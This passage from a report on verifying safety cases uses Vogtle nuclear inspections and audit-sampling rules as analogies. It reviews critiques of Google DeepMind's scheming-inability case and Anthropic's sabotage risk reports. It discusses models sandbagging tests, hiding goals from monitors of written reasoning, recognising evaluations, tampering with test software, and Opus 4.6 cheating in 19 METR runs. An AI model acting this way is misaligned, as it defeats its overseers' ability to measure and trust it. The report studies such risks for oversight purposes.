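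### What the Vogtle sample supports

NRC staff used their judgement to pick the entries they expected to learn most from. This may well have been the best use of their time, but it means the targeted entries differ from the others by design. The NRC describes its sample as diverse and the results as representative of all the entries, but the results have no statistical confidence level and can't be used to calculate how many of the other entries might be false.

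If the NRC had drawn its 138 entries at random from the 364 and found them all true, it could have ruled out seven or more false entries at 95% confidence. Up to six could still have been false, and the NRC had to find that every criterion was met.

The NRC based that finding on more than the sample. Southern Nuclear had checked all 364 entries, NRC staff had read all the notices, and inspectors stationed at the site reviewed the company's problem reports daily. The sample mainly tested whether the company's checking worked. If that checking worked, the NRC had reason to trust the company's results for entries that no inspector had examined.

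The NRC also published the list of targeted entries while construction was under way. Southern Nuclear could therefore have taken more care over those entries than the rest, although nothing suggests that it did.

What we can infer about the unexamined entries from the company's checking also depends on who is doing the work. When Westinghouse went bankrupt and the project changed its lead contractors, the NRC inspected the quality-assurance programme again.

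### The cable faults at Unit 3

The NRC's approach assumes that inspections will reveal weaknesses in a company's system for finding and correcting problems. Events at Unit 3 in 2020 and 2021 tested that assumption.

A reactor's duplicate safety equipment gives real protection only if the cables for the duplicates are kept apart from each other and from ordinary cables, because a fault in one cable could damage those nearby. The NRC (2021) explained in a press release that raceways, the trays and conduits that carry the cables, keep a single event from disabling the duplicates together.

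The sequence of events in NRC's *Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Units 3 and 4* (2021) begins on 28 July 2020, when Southern Nuclear reported that workers had wrongly installed some nuts on six racks of safety batteries. In September, it reported other faults in the racks, including loose connections and cross braces that did not follow the manufacturer's specifications. An investigation completed in December blamed vague work instructions and inspection forms. It also found that staff had noticed several installation problems earlier but had treated them as "work in progress". They had fixed each one on the spot without reporting it, so nobody noticed the pattern.

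In November and December 2020, the company filed 57 reports about cables that were too close together. It searched more widely in January and found more of these cables, and it stopped work on 18 March 2021. A second investigation, completed in April, found that quality-control inspectors had checked the installations but missed some of the faults. It traced the problem to a culture in which workers did not follow standards and leaders did not consistently correct them.

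In April, NRC inspectors also found cables too close together inside switchgear cabinets, which are part of the equipment for shutting down the reactor and its coolant pumps. The company's search had concentrated on raceways, and it did not record a need to look inside panels until 6 July, after NRC inspectors had spent two weeks on a special inspection.

By November, the count was about 600 separation faults in 22 systems, and the cabinet problem affected 16 cabinets. In *Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Unit 3* (2021), the NRC rated both findings White, which means low to moderate safety significance and is one step above its lowest rating. It had considered a higher rating for the cabinets, but the faults had not disabled any equipment. They would have mattered only if an ordinary cable failed and damaged a safety cable beside it. Southern Nuclear used a risk calculation to argue for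 the lowest rating. The NRC thought the method had merit, but was not satisfied that the calculation fully captured how one cause might disable several systems at once.

The two sides also disagreed about how widespread the faults were. Southern Nuclear said its initial search had found bad separation in only 7% of the installed cables and raceways. The NRC replied that this figure covered only the faults known by the end of April and left out structural problems with the raceways. An error rate calculated while a search is still expanding is better treated as a minimum. Even at 7%, an inspector choosing installations at random from a long list would need 42 checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one fault. The NRC's manual lists cable separation among the subjects suited to bundling, but a bundle that relied on a handful of samples could easily have missed the problem.

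Southern Nuclear argued that the two findings were examples of one deficiency and should count once. The NRC kept them separate because they involved different requirements and were discovered in different ways. That is a reasonable way to count violations, but the possible connection matters more to a checker deciding where to look next. If quality control missed faults in raceways, there was reason to doubt everything else the same inspectors had approved, including the cabinets.

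The case gives mixed support to the NRC's approach. Inspectors found the cabinet faults, and the NRC pushed the company to widen its search before the reactor had any fuel. But the company found the first raceway faults itself, after its quality control had missed some of them. The closure notices depended on the system meant to ensure the quality of the uninspected work, and for a time that system was not working.

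### Projecting errors to the unchecked claims

ISA 530, the international standard on audit sampling, requires financial auditors who find an error in a sample to investigate its nature and cause and consider how it might affect other parts of the audit. When they test amounts of money, they must also use the errors in the sample to estimate the total error in the whole set of records.

Suppose a checker in the invented case draws 60 of the 200 subclaims at random and finds three false. The error rate in the sample is 5%, so the best estimate is that seven of the other 140 are also false, but the range is wide. At 95% confidence, the upper limit is 22 false subclaims on the whole list, including the three already found, so up to 19 of the unchecked ones could be false.

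If the developer corrects the three errors, all 60 sampled claims will be true, but the other 140 will still contain an estimated seven errors because the corrections change only claims that the checker happened to draw. The developer could therefore mislead readers by reporting only that it has resolved every error the checker found.

The estimated number of false claims is higher if the checker misses some. If the checker detects 70% of false claims (a sensitivity of 0.7), three detected errors give an estimate of about 4.3 false claims in the sample and 14 on the whole list. After those three are corrected, about 11 would remain, including one or two that the checker examined and passed.

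Developers often say that an error was a one-off. ISA 530 calls such an error an anomaly and allows auditors to leave it out of the projection, but only in "extremely rare circumstances". They must first do extra work to become highly certain that the error is not representative of the other records. If the developer blames a typing mistake by one contractor, for example, the checker could examine everything else that contractor typed. The developer's assurance that it won't happen again would not provide that certainty. At Vogtle, workers who fixed faults on the spot without filing reports were in effect treating each fault as an anomaly, and they left no record that could have proved them wrong.

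ISA 530 also covers errors that share a feature, such as location, product line or time period. The auditor may then decide to identify every item with that feature and examine those too. The standard adds that such errors may be intentional and could point to fraud.

When false claims share a feature, the remaining errors can be much easier to find. Suppose the checker drew three claims from each of the 20 groups, and the three false ones all came from the group that shares a fine-tuning recipe. The estimate is still seven more false claims, but they are now probably the other seven in that group. Because the checker now knows the recipe, those seven would take half a day each, or three and a half expert-days in total. Checking all 140 unexamined claims would take 280 expert-days.

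### Searching for everything the fault affected

An extent-of-condition review is a search for every other item that a newly found fault could have affected. Nuclear inspectors also ask about the "extent of cause", meaning what else the underlying cause could have damaged, perhaps in a different way.

In the invented case, the checker might find that the fine-tuning runs stopped too early because of a wrong setting. A review of the condition covers every run with that setting, which may be only the ten in the group. The checker then finds that an engineer copied the setting from an old project and nobody reviewed it. A review of the cause covers every result that relied on unreviewed settings, which might be 40 claims in eight groups. Some of those may have a different fault, such as a time limit that is too short, which a search for the original wrong setting would miss.

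At Vogtle, a search based on the condition led from one raceway to others. It would have reached the cabinets sooner if it had been based on the cause, because part of the cause was that quality-control inspectors had missed separation faults.

For such a review, the developer has to be able to list every claim that a given tool, setting or person affected. The NRC had to rebuild some of these links later because its inspectors had reported faults at suppliers' factories without always making clear which acceptance criteria were affected. An audit completed in October 2018 identified 18 more supplier findings that were relevant to ITAAC. A developer that records the recipe, grader and author of every result from the start can produce such a list in minutes.

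If the list is short, the checker can examine every claim on it. If it is long, the checker can take a new random sample from it, but should keep the results separate from those of the original sample, as with any claims chosen on suspicion.

The groups outside the review may also contain false claims. If each of the 20 groups contains one false claim and the checker draws three claims from each, about six groups will reveal an error. Once the developer corrects those six completely, the other 14 groups will still contain 14 false claims. Yet their 42 clean checks, taken alone, would seem to show that they contain at most eight. That limit does not apply because the checker selected these groups for their clean samples. The original projection has to stand until there is evidence that the cause was confined to the corrected groups, or until a new random sample from the other groups contains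 no errors.

New information can also undermine a claim that the checker has already accepted. At Vogtle, Southern Nuclear had to notify the NRC if it learned something after sending a closure notice that materially changed the grounds for that notice. It did this for four entries at Unit 4. NRC-approved guidance recommends reporting such information within seven days of discovery, or within 24 hours once the company has declared the whole list complete. A safety case could have a similar rule, under which finding a fault in a tool reopens every claim that depends on that tool.

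Someone other than the developer should test whether the corrections worked, because a developer that missed the errors once may miss them again. The NRC planned its own room-by-room inspections for the cable faults. According to the NRC's *10 CFR 52.103(g) Basis Document Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Unit 3*, it closed the two White findings after an inspection in March 2022, having concluded that Southern Nuclear understood the causes and had done or planned enough to prevent a recurrence.

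Related faults still turned up. Coovert (2022), in *Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Units 3 and 4*, reports that in early 2022 inspectors found that the battery racks at Unit 3 still did not match the approved design, more than a year after the company finished investigating them. In June 2022, three months after closing the White findings, the NRC recorded separation faults in the cables for four valves. It rated the rack and valve findings Green, its lowest level of significance, and the company corrected the racks. But each of these faults was material to an acceptance criterion, and the NRC could not let the reactor operate until all the acceptance criteria were met.

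## What reviews of real AI safety cases found, and whether a sample would have found it

Outside reviewers have published detailed criticism of only a few AI safety cases. They read each one in full, so we can ask which of their concerns a checker could have found by sampling.

### Google DeepMind's argument that its model could not scheme

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It is an inability argument with two branches. In the first, the company argues that to cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and of the setting it works in. In the second, the company uses five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness to argue that Gemini lacks these abilities.

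*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of this argument by six people, who each spent about one day a week on it for three months and worked from published documents. Google DeepMind clarified the intended meaning of the top claim before the review started and could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers report no reply to their criticisms.

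To avoid groupthink, each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down doubts. The team then followed Assurance 2.0. Two reviewers each took one branch, looked for "defeaters" (reasons why a step might not hold) and criticised each other's findings. The team also worked out for itself how severe harm could occur, and wrote three "counter-cases", which are arguments that the safety case does not justify its conclusion. The published list has 20 defeaters, ten of which Google DeepMind had already acknowledged. The company still expected its argument to hold in the near future, but did not estimate the remaining risks or explain why they were acceptable.

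The top claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but the supporting argument covers only harm through scheming. The reviewers understood that the company had chosen the broad wording deliberately because it assumed that human oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model schemed. The company did not define severe harm, so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant deployment within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

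The stealth requirement depends on a subclaim that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. Google DeepMind cited "threat modelling and examples" as evidence, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of assertion. As counterexamples, they cited a faulty 2024 update from the security company CrowdStrike, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and a faulty 2012 software release at the trading firm Knight Capital, which cost the firm more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The CrowdStrike outage exceeded the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, but Knight Capital's loss did not. Both were accidents, so they are weak evidence of how well oversight stops someone who intends harm. But the subclaim makes no exception for accidents, so the CrowdStrike outage is enough to contradict it.

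The reviewers also counted only about three distinct tests among the eleven for situational awareness. In nine of the eleven, the model had to notice that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file. The reviewers thought that only two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support to the company's claim and that two others were weak evidence against it. In one of the two that counted against the claim, models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection.

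Google DeepMind acknowledged that a model might deliberately do badly on a test (sandbagging) but took no steps to rule this out. It also tested the model mainly without the tools, memory and detailed instructions it might have in use, and these could give it the information about its situation that it lacked in the tests. Barrett and colleagues concluded that the results moderately support the claim that Gemini does badly on these tasks, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks the abilities that would matter in deployment. They tried to score the evidence numerically but published no figures, partly because the pieces of evidence overlapped.

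The last counter-case concerns the company rather than the model. Test results for one version of a model may not apply to the next, and a model used inside the company might be able to tamper with the software that tests it. Google DeepMind's safety case makes no claims about how the company controls changes, protects its tests or makes sure its safety staff are competent.

The reviewers judged the argument by the standard for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used it to make such a decision or had published it as research. If it was research, some of the gaps are less serious. The reviewers also called the argument unusually explicit and said its shortcomings reflect the state of the field.

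### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR had far more access to Anthropic than these reviewers had to Google DeepMind. In Anthropic's risk reports, sabotage means misaligned actions that an AI system takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the sabotage risk from the company's models as of summer 2025 was very low but not fully negligible.

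METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists the material METR received: the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, sample data from tests of the models' behaviour, and answers to its questions in writing and in calls. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that nobody had observed the model sandbagging. To check the answers, METR planned to interview employees who had not seen them. It managed only one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistency.

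In one of its answers, Anthropic first stated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to keep bad intentions out of the text that monitors read. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

METR still had three significant objections to the final version. A model might learn to hide its goals without ever reasoning about them in writing. It might also recognise when it was being tested. And Anthropic had not explained how it judged the complexity of the actions that some kinds of sabotage would require. The final review also listed nine minor issues. An earlier draft of the review had listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones.

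METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's next report, on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic described eight routes to sabotage and made four main claims about why the risk was low. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but was uncertain about one of the four claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. The review listed eight significant issues and 15 minor ones.

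METR had two main disagreements with Anthropic. The first was about the tests of the model's goals and behaviour. Many used artificial scenarios that the model might have recognised, and METR knew of misbehaviour that the tests had missed. For example, METR found 19 runs in its own tests in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for the previous model, though it had not looked for cheating in quite the same way in the two models.

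The second was about the limits of the model's abilities. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. At first, three had said this was likely and two that it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up, and METR worried that they might have felt pressured to.

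In 2025, Anthropic listed as a condition of its argument that Claude was not used at scale at any other major AI developer, where safeguards might be weaker. METR also noticed that Anthropic left this condition out in 2026.

After Anthropic revised the report, METR withdrew two significant issues and six minor ones. The revision improved Anthropic's argument without changing the model. METR was confident partly because of evidence from outside the report, since Opus 4.6 had by then been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

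In May, METR (2026) was more critical of another Anthropic report, which argues that there is very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. METR agreed with this conclusion because of its own tests and because nobody had reported the model automating a major field. Based on the report alone, it would probably have disagreed. It found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely.

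METR expected Anthropic to revise this report too, and recommended that readers use its review of the original version. This is the same principle as scoring the frozen wording of a claim. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR took the expected changes into account and still thought the conclusion lacked adequate support.

Anthropic could veto publication of METR's review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, and METR reworded one minor issue to protect confidential information. METR wants developers' rights in future reviews to cover only redactions. Outside review is also optional. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern Anthropic, could have requested an external review of the company's August 2026 report but had not.

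### Sorting the concerns

The table sorts the main concerns into four kinds: a false subclaim, a weak warrant, a missing claim, and a conclusion that goes further than its evidence supports. The reviewers did not use these categories. The sorting is this report's interpretation, and some concerns could fit more than one category.

The table includes a correction from Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on the model Claude Mythos Preview. Three days after publication, Anthropic clarified that testers had attacked only one key component of its monitoring system. The table leaves out most of METR's minor issues. METR classed 12 of the 15 minor issues in its first Opus 4.6 review as problems of reasoning, so most of them would probably count as weak warrants.

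| Kind | Concern | Could a random draw from the claim list have exposed it? | Shared source |
|---|---|---|---|
| False subclaim | Google DeepMind: people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm | Yes | Too much trust in oversight |
| False subclaim | Anthropic, 2025: training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning | Yes, if on the list | Weakens two of the three main claims |
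| False subclaim | Anthropic, automated research: the survey count, which treats a missing answer as a "no" | Yes | None found |
| Weak warrant | Google DeepMind: severe harm requires both stealth and situational awareness | Yes, if the warrant is drawn | Too much trust in oversight |
| Weak warrant | Google DeepMind: a model that fails the tests lacks the abilities | Yes, if the warrant is drawn | Nine tests follow one pattern |
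| Weak warrant | Anthropic, 2025: hidden goals would show in written reasoning | Yes, if the warrant is drawn | Training pressure on reasoning |
| Weak warrant | Anthropic, 2025 and Opus 4.6: a model that behaves well in tests has no dangerous goals | Yes, if the warrant is drawn | Evaluation awareness, in both reports |
| Weak warrant | Anthropic, Opus 4.6 and automated research: staff surveys show what the model cannot do | Yes, if the warrant is drawn | Reliance on surveys, in both reports |
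| Missing claim | Google DeepMind: the model did its best in the tests | No | Affects all 16 tests |
| Missing claim | Google DeepMind: the company controls changes, protects its tests and has competent safety staff | No | None found |
| Missing claim | Anthropic, 2025 and Opus 4.6: what abilities sabotage would require | Partly | Same gap in both reports |
| Missing claim | Anthropic, Opus 4.6: other stages of training do not produce dangerous goals | No | None found |
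| Missing claim | Anthropic, Opus 4.6: no other major developer uses Claude at scale | No | None found |
| Missing claim | Anthropic, automated research: AI will not greatly speed up AI research before automating it | No | None found |
| Conclusion too wide | Google DeepMind: the top claim covers all severe harm, the argument only scheming | No | Vague description of system and deployment |
| Conclusion too wide | Google DeepMind: results for the model alone applied to the deployed system | No | Vague description of system and deployment |
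| Conclusion too wide | Anthropic, Opus 4.6: the model has little ability to reason covertly, without a test that brings out its full ability | Yes | None found |
| Conclusion too wide | Anthropic, Mythos Preview: testers attacked the monitoring system | Yes | None found |

A random sample of subclaims could have exposed five of the 18 concerns outright, one in each of the five documents. A 30% sample of each document's subclaims would have included one or two of the five on average. The sample could have included the claim about training pressure only if someone had added it to the list of subclaims, because Anthropic made that claim in answer to METR's checklist. The five also differ in importance. One miscounted survey answer probably changed nothing, while the subclaim about oversight is the reason Google DeepMind gives for requiring such a high level of stealth.

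A checker who examined every warrant could have found five more. Confirming Google DeepMind's test scores, for example, would not have shown whether the tests measure the right ability.

Sampling could have revealed one of the six missing claims. If the checker had drawn one of Anthropic's ratings of how complex a kind of sabotage would be, they would have found no explanation for the rating. No sample could have revealed the other five missing claims or two of the wide conclusions.

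Preparing the claim list might still have exposed some of these omissions. An extractor who wrote out the reasoning behind Google DeepMind's top claim would have had to explain why a model that "cannot scheme" also "cannot cause severe harm". Comparing Anthropic's 2025 and 2026 lists would have shown that the condition about other developers had been dropped. A standard checklist like METR's, which explicitly covers sandbagging, can also reveal a claim the developer left out.

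Reviewers can also look for missing dangers by assessing the risk without starting from the developer's argument. METR tried this in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and published the results in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

Four of METR's eight significant issues with the first Opus 4.6 report come from the same doubt, that Anthropic's tests might not detect bad behaviour. METR traced this doubt through the argument, in effect doing an extent-of-condition review, and found that it weakened the case against three of the eight routes to sabotage. Counting the four issues as separate errors would overstate how careless Anthropic was, but fixing only one would leave the other parts of the argument open to the same doubt.

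### How much these reviews can tell us

The sorting covers five documents from two companies, all short enough for reviewers to read in full instead of sampling. METR took two weeks to send Anthropic its first draft on Opus 4.6. The results may not apply to a safety case of several hundred pages.

The reviewers also chose which parts to examine. They found few false subclaims, perhaps because they spent most of their time on the reasoning and could check little of the raw evidence. Barrett and colleagues had none of Google DeepMind's internal records. In 2025, METR could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into its newer model. In 2026, Anthropic told METR privately that one of its own experiments on covert behaviour had methodological problems, which made METR slightly more suspicious of the others. A random sample with full access to the data might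 have found more false subclaims than these reviews did.

Nobody knows how many errors the reviewers missed. No one planted known errors to measure what share of them the reviewers would catch. Capture-recapture would not work on the findings of METR and Anthropic's internal reviewers, because METR had seen drafts of the internal reviews, so the two sets of findings were not independent. The six people who reviewed Google DeepMind's case did first read it separately, but their paper combines their doubts and does not say how many of them two or more reviewers shared. When the six returned to their first notes at the end, they found points that nobody had followed up, including the assumption that a model either can scheme or cannot.

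### Judging how the whole argument fits together

Some faults appear only when a checker considers several claims together. In their August 2026 paper on understanding, Barrett and colleagues invented a company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people. RobotCorp wants an AI agent to write code for its products, and the danger is that the agent might be scheming. The team chose this danger because it could draw on Google DeepMind's safety case and the review of it.

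The team assessed RobotCorp's argument for internal and external coherence. An argument is internally coherent if its claims fit together logically and support the top claim with enough confidence. It is externally coherent if it agrees with what people know from other sources, or if someone has explained why it does not.

The team withdrew a warrant about oversight that RobotCorp's case had inherited. It also raised three timing challenges to a claim about taking the agent down: the delay between detecting a problem and responding, the growth of the agent's abilities during the period the claim covered, and code already in shipped products.

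Checking claims one at a time can miss such a problem. Suppose it is true that RobotCorp can shut the agent down within a day of detecting a fault, and that its robots install new code every night. A checker who sampled either subclaim would pass it. But together the subclaims mean that harmful code could reach the robots before the shutdown, and shutting the agent down would not remove it.

If those two were among the 200 subclaims in the invented case, a random sample of 60 would include both with a probability of

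60/200 × 59/199 ≈ 8.9%,

compared with 30% for a single subclaim. For a problem that depends on three subclaims, the chance falls to 2.6%. The checker would also have to notice the connection, and 60 subclaims form 1,770 pairs. Examining the warrants helps, because the warrant above the two subclaims would state that a quick shutdown is enough to prevent harm. If the subclaims are in different branches, the conflict may be visible only at the top of the argument, where a checker has to keep the whole case in mind.

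Google DeepMind's argument has a conflict of this kind. One branch is about a model at work inside a company, but most of the tests in the other branch are of the model alone. Each branch can look reasonable until someone compares the systems the two branches describe.

A check of external coherence uses evidence from outside the case. The CrowdStrike outage counted against Google DeepMind's view of oversight, and weeks of public use without a major incident counted in favour of Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6. Neither piece of evidence would have come up in a sample of the developers' own claims.

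A coherent argument can still be wrong if all its claims rest on one mistaken assumption. The RobotCorp trial is also weak evidence that the method works, because the same team invented the company, developed its safety case and judged the result. The team found that they could apply the method, and it led them to change the system and the decision as well as the argument. They did not test whether it finds faults that an ordinary review would miss.
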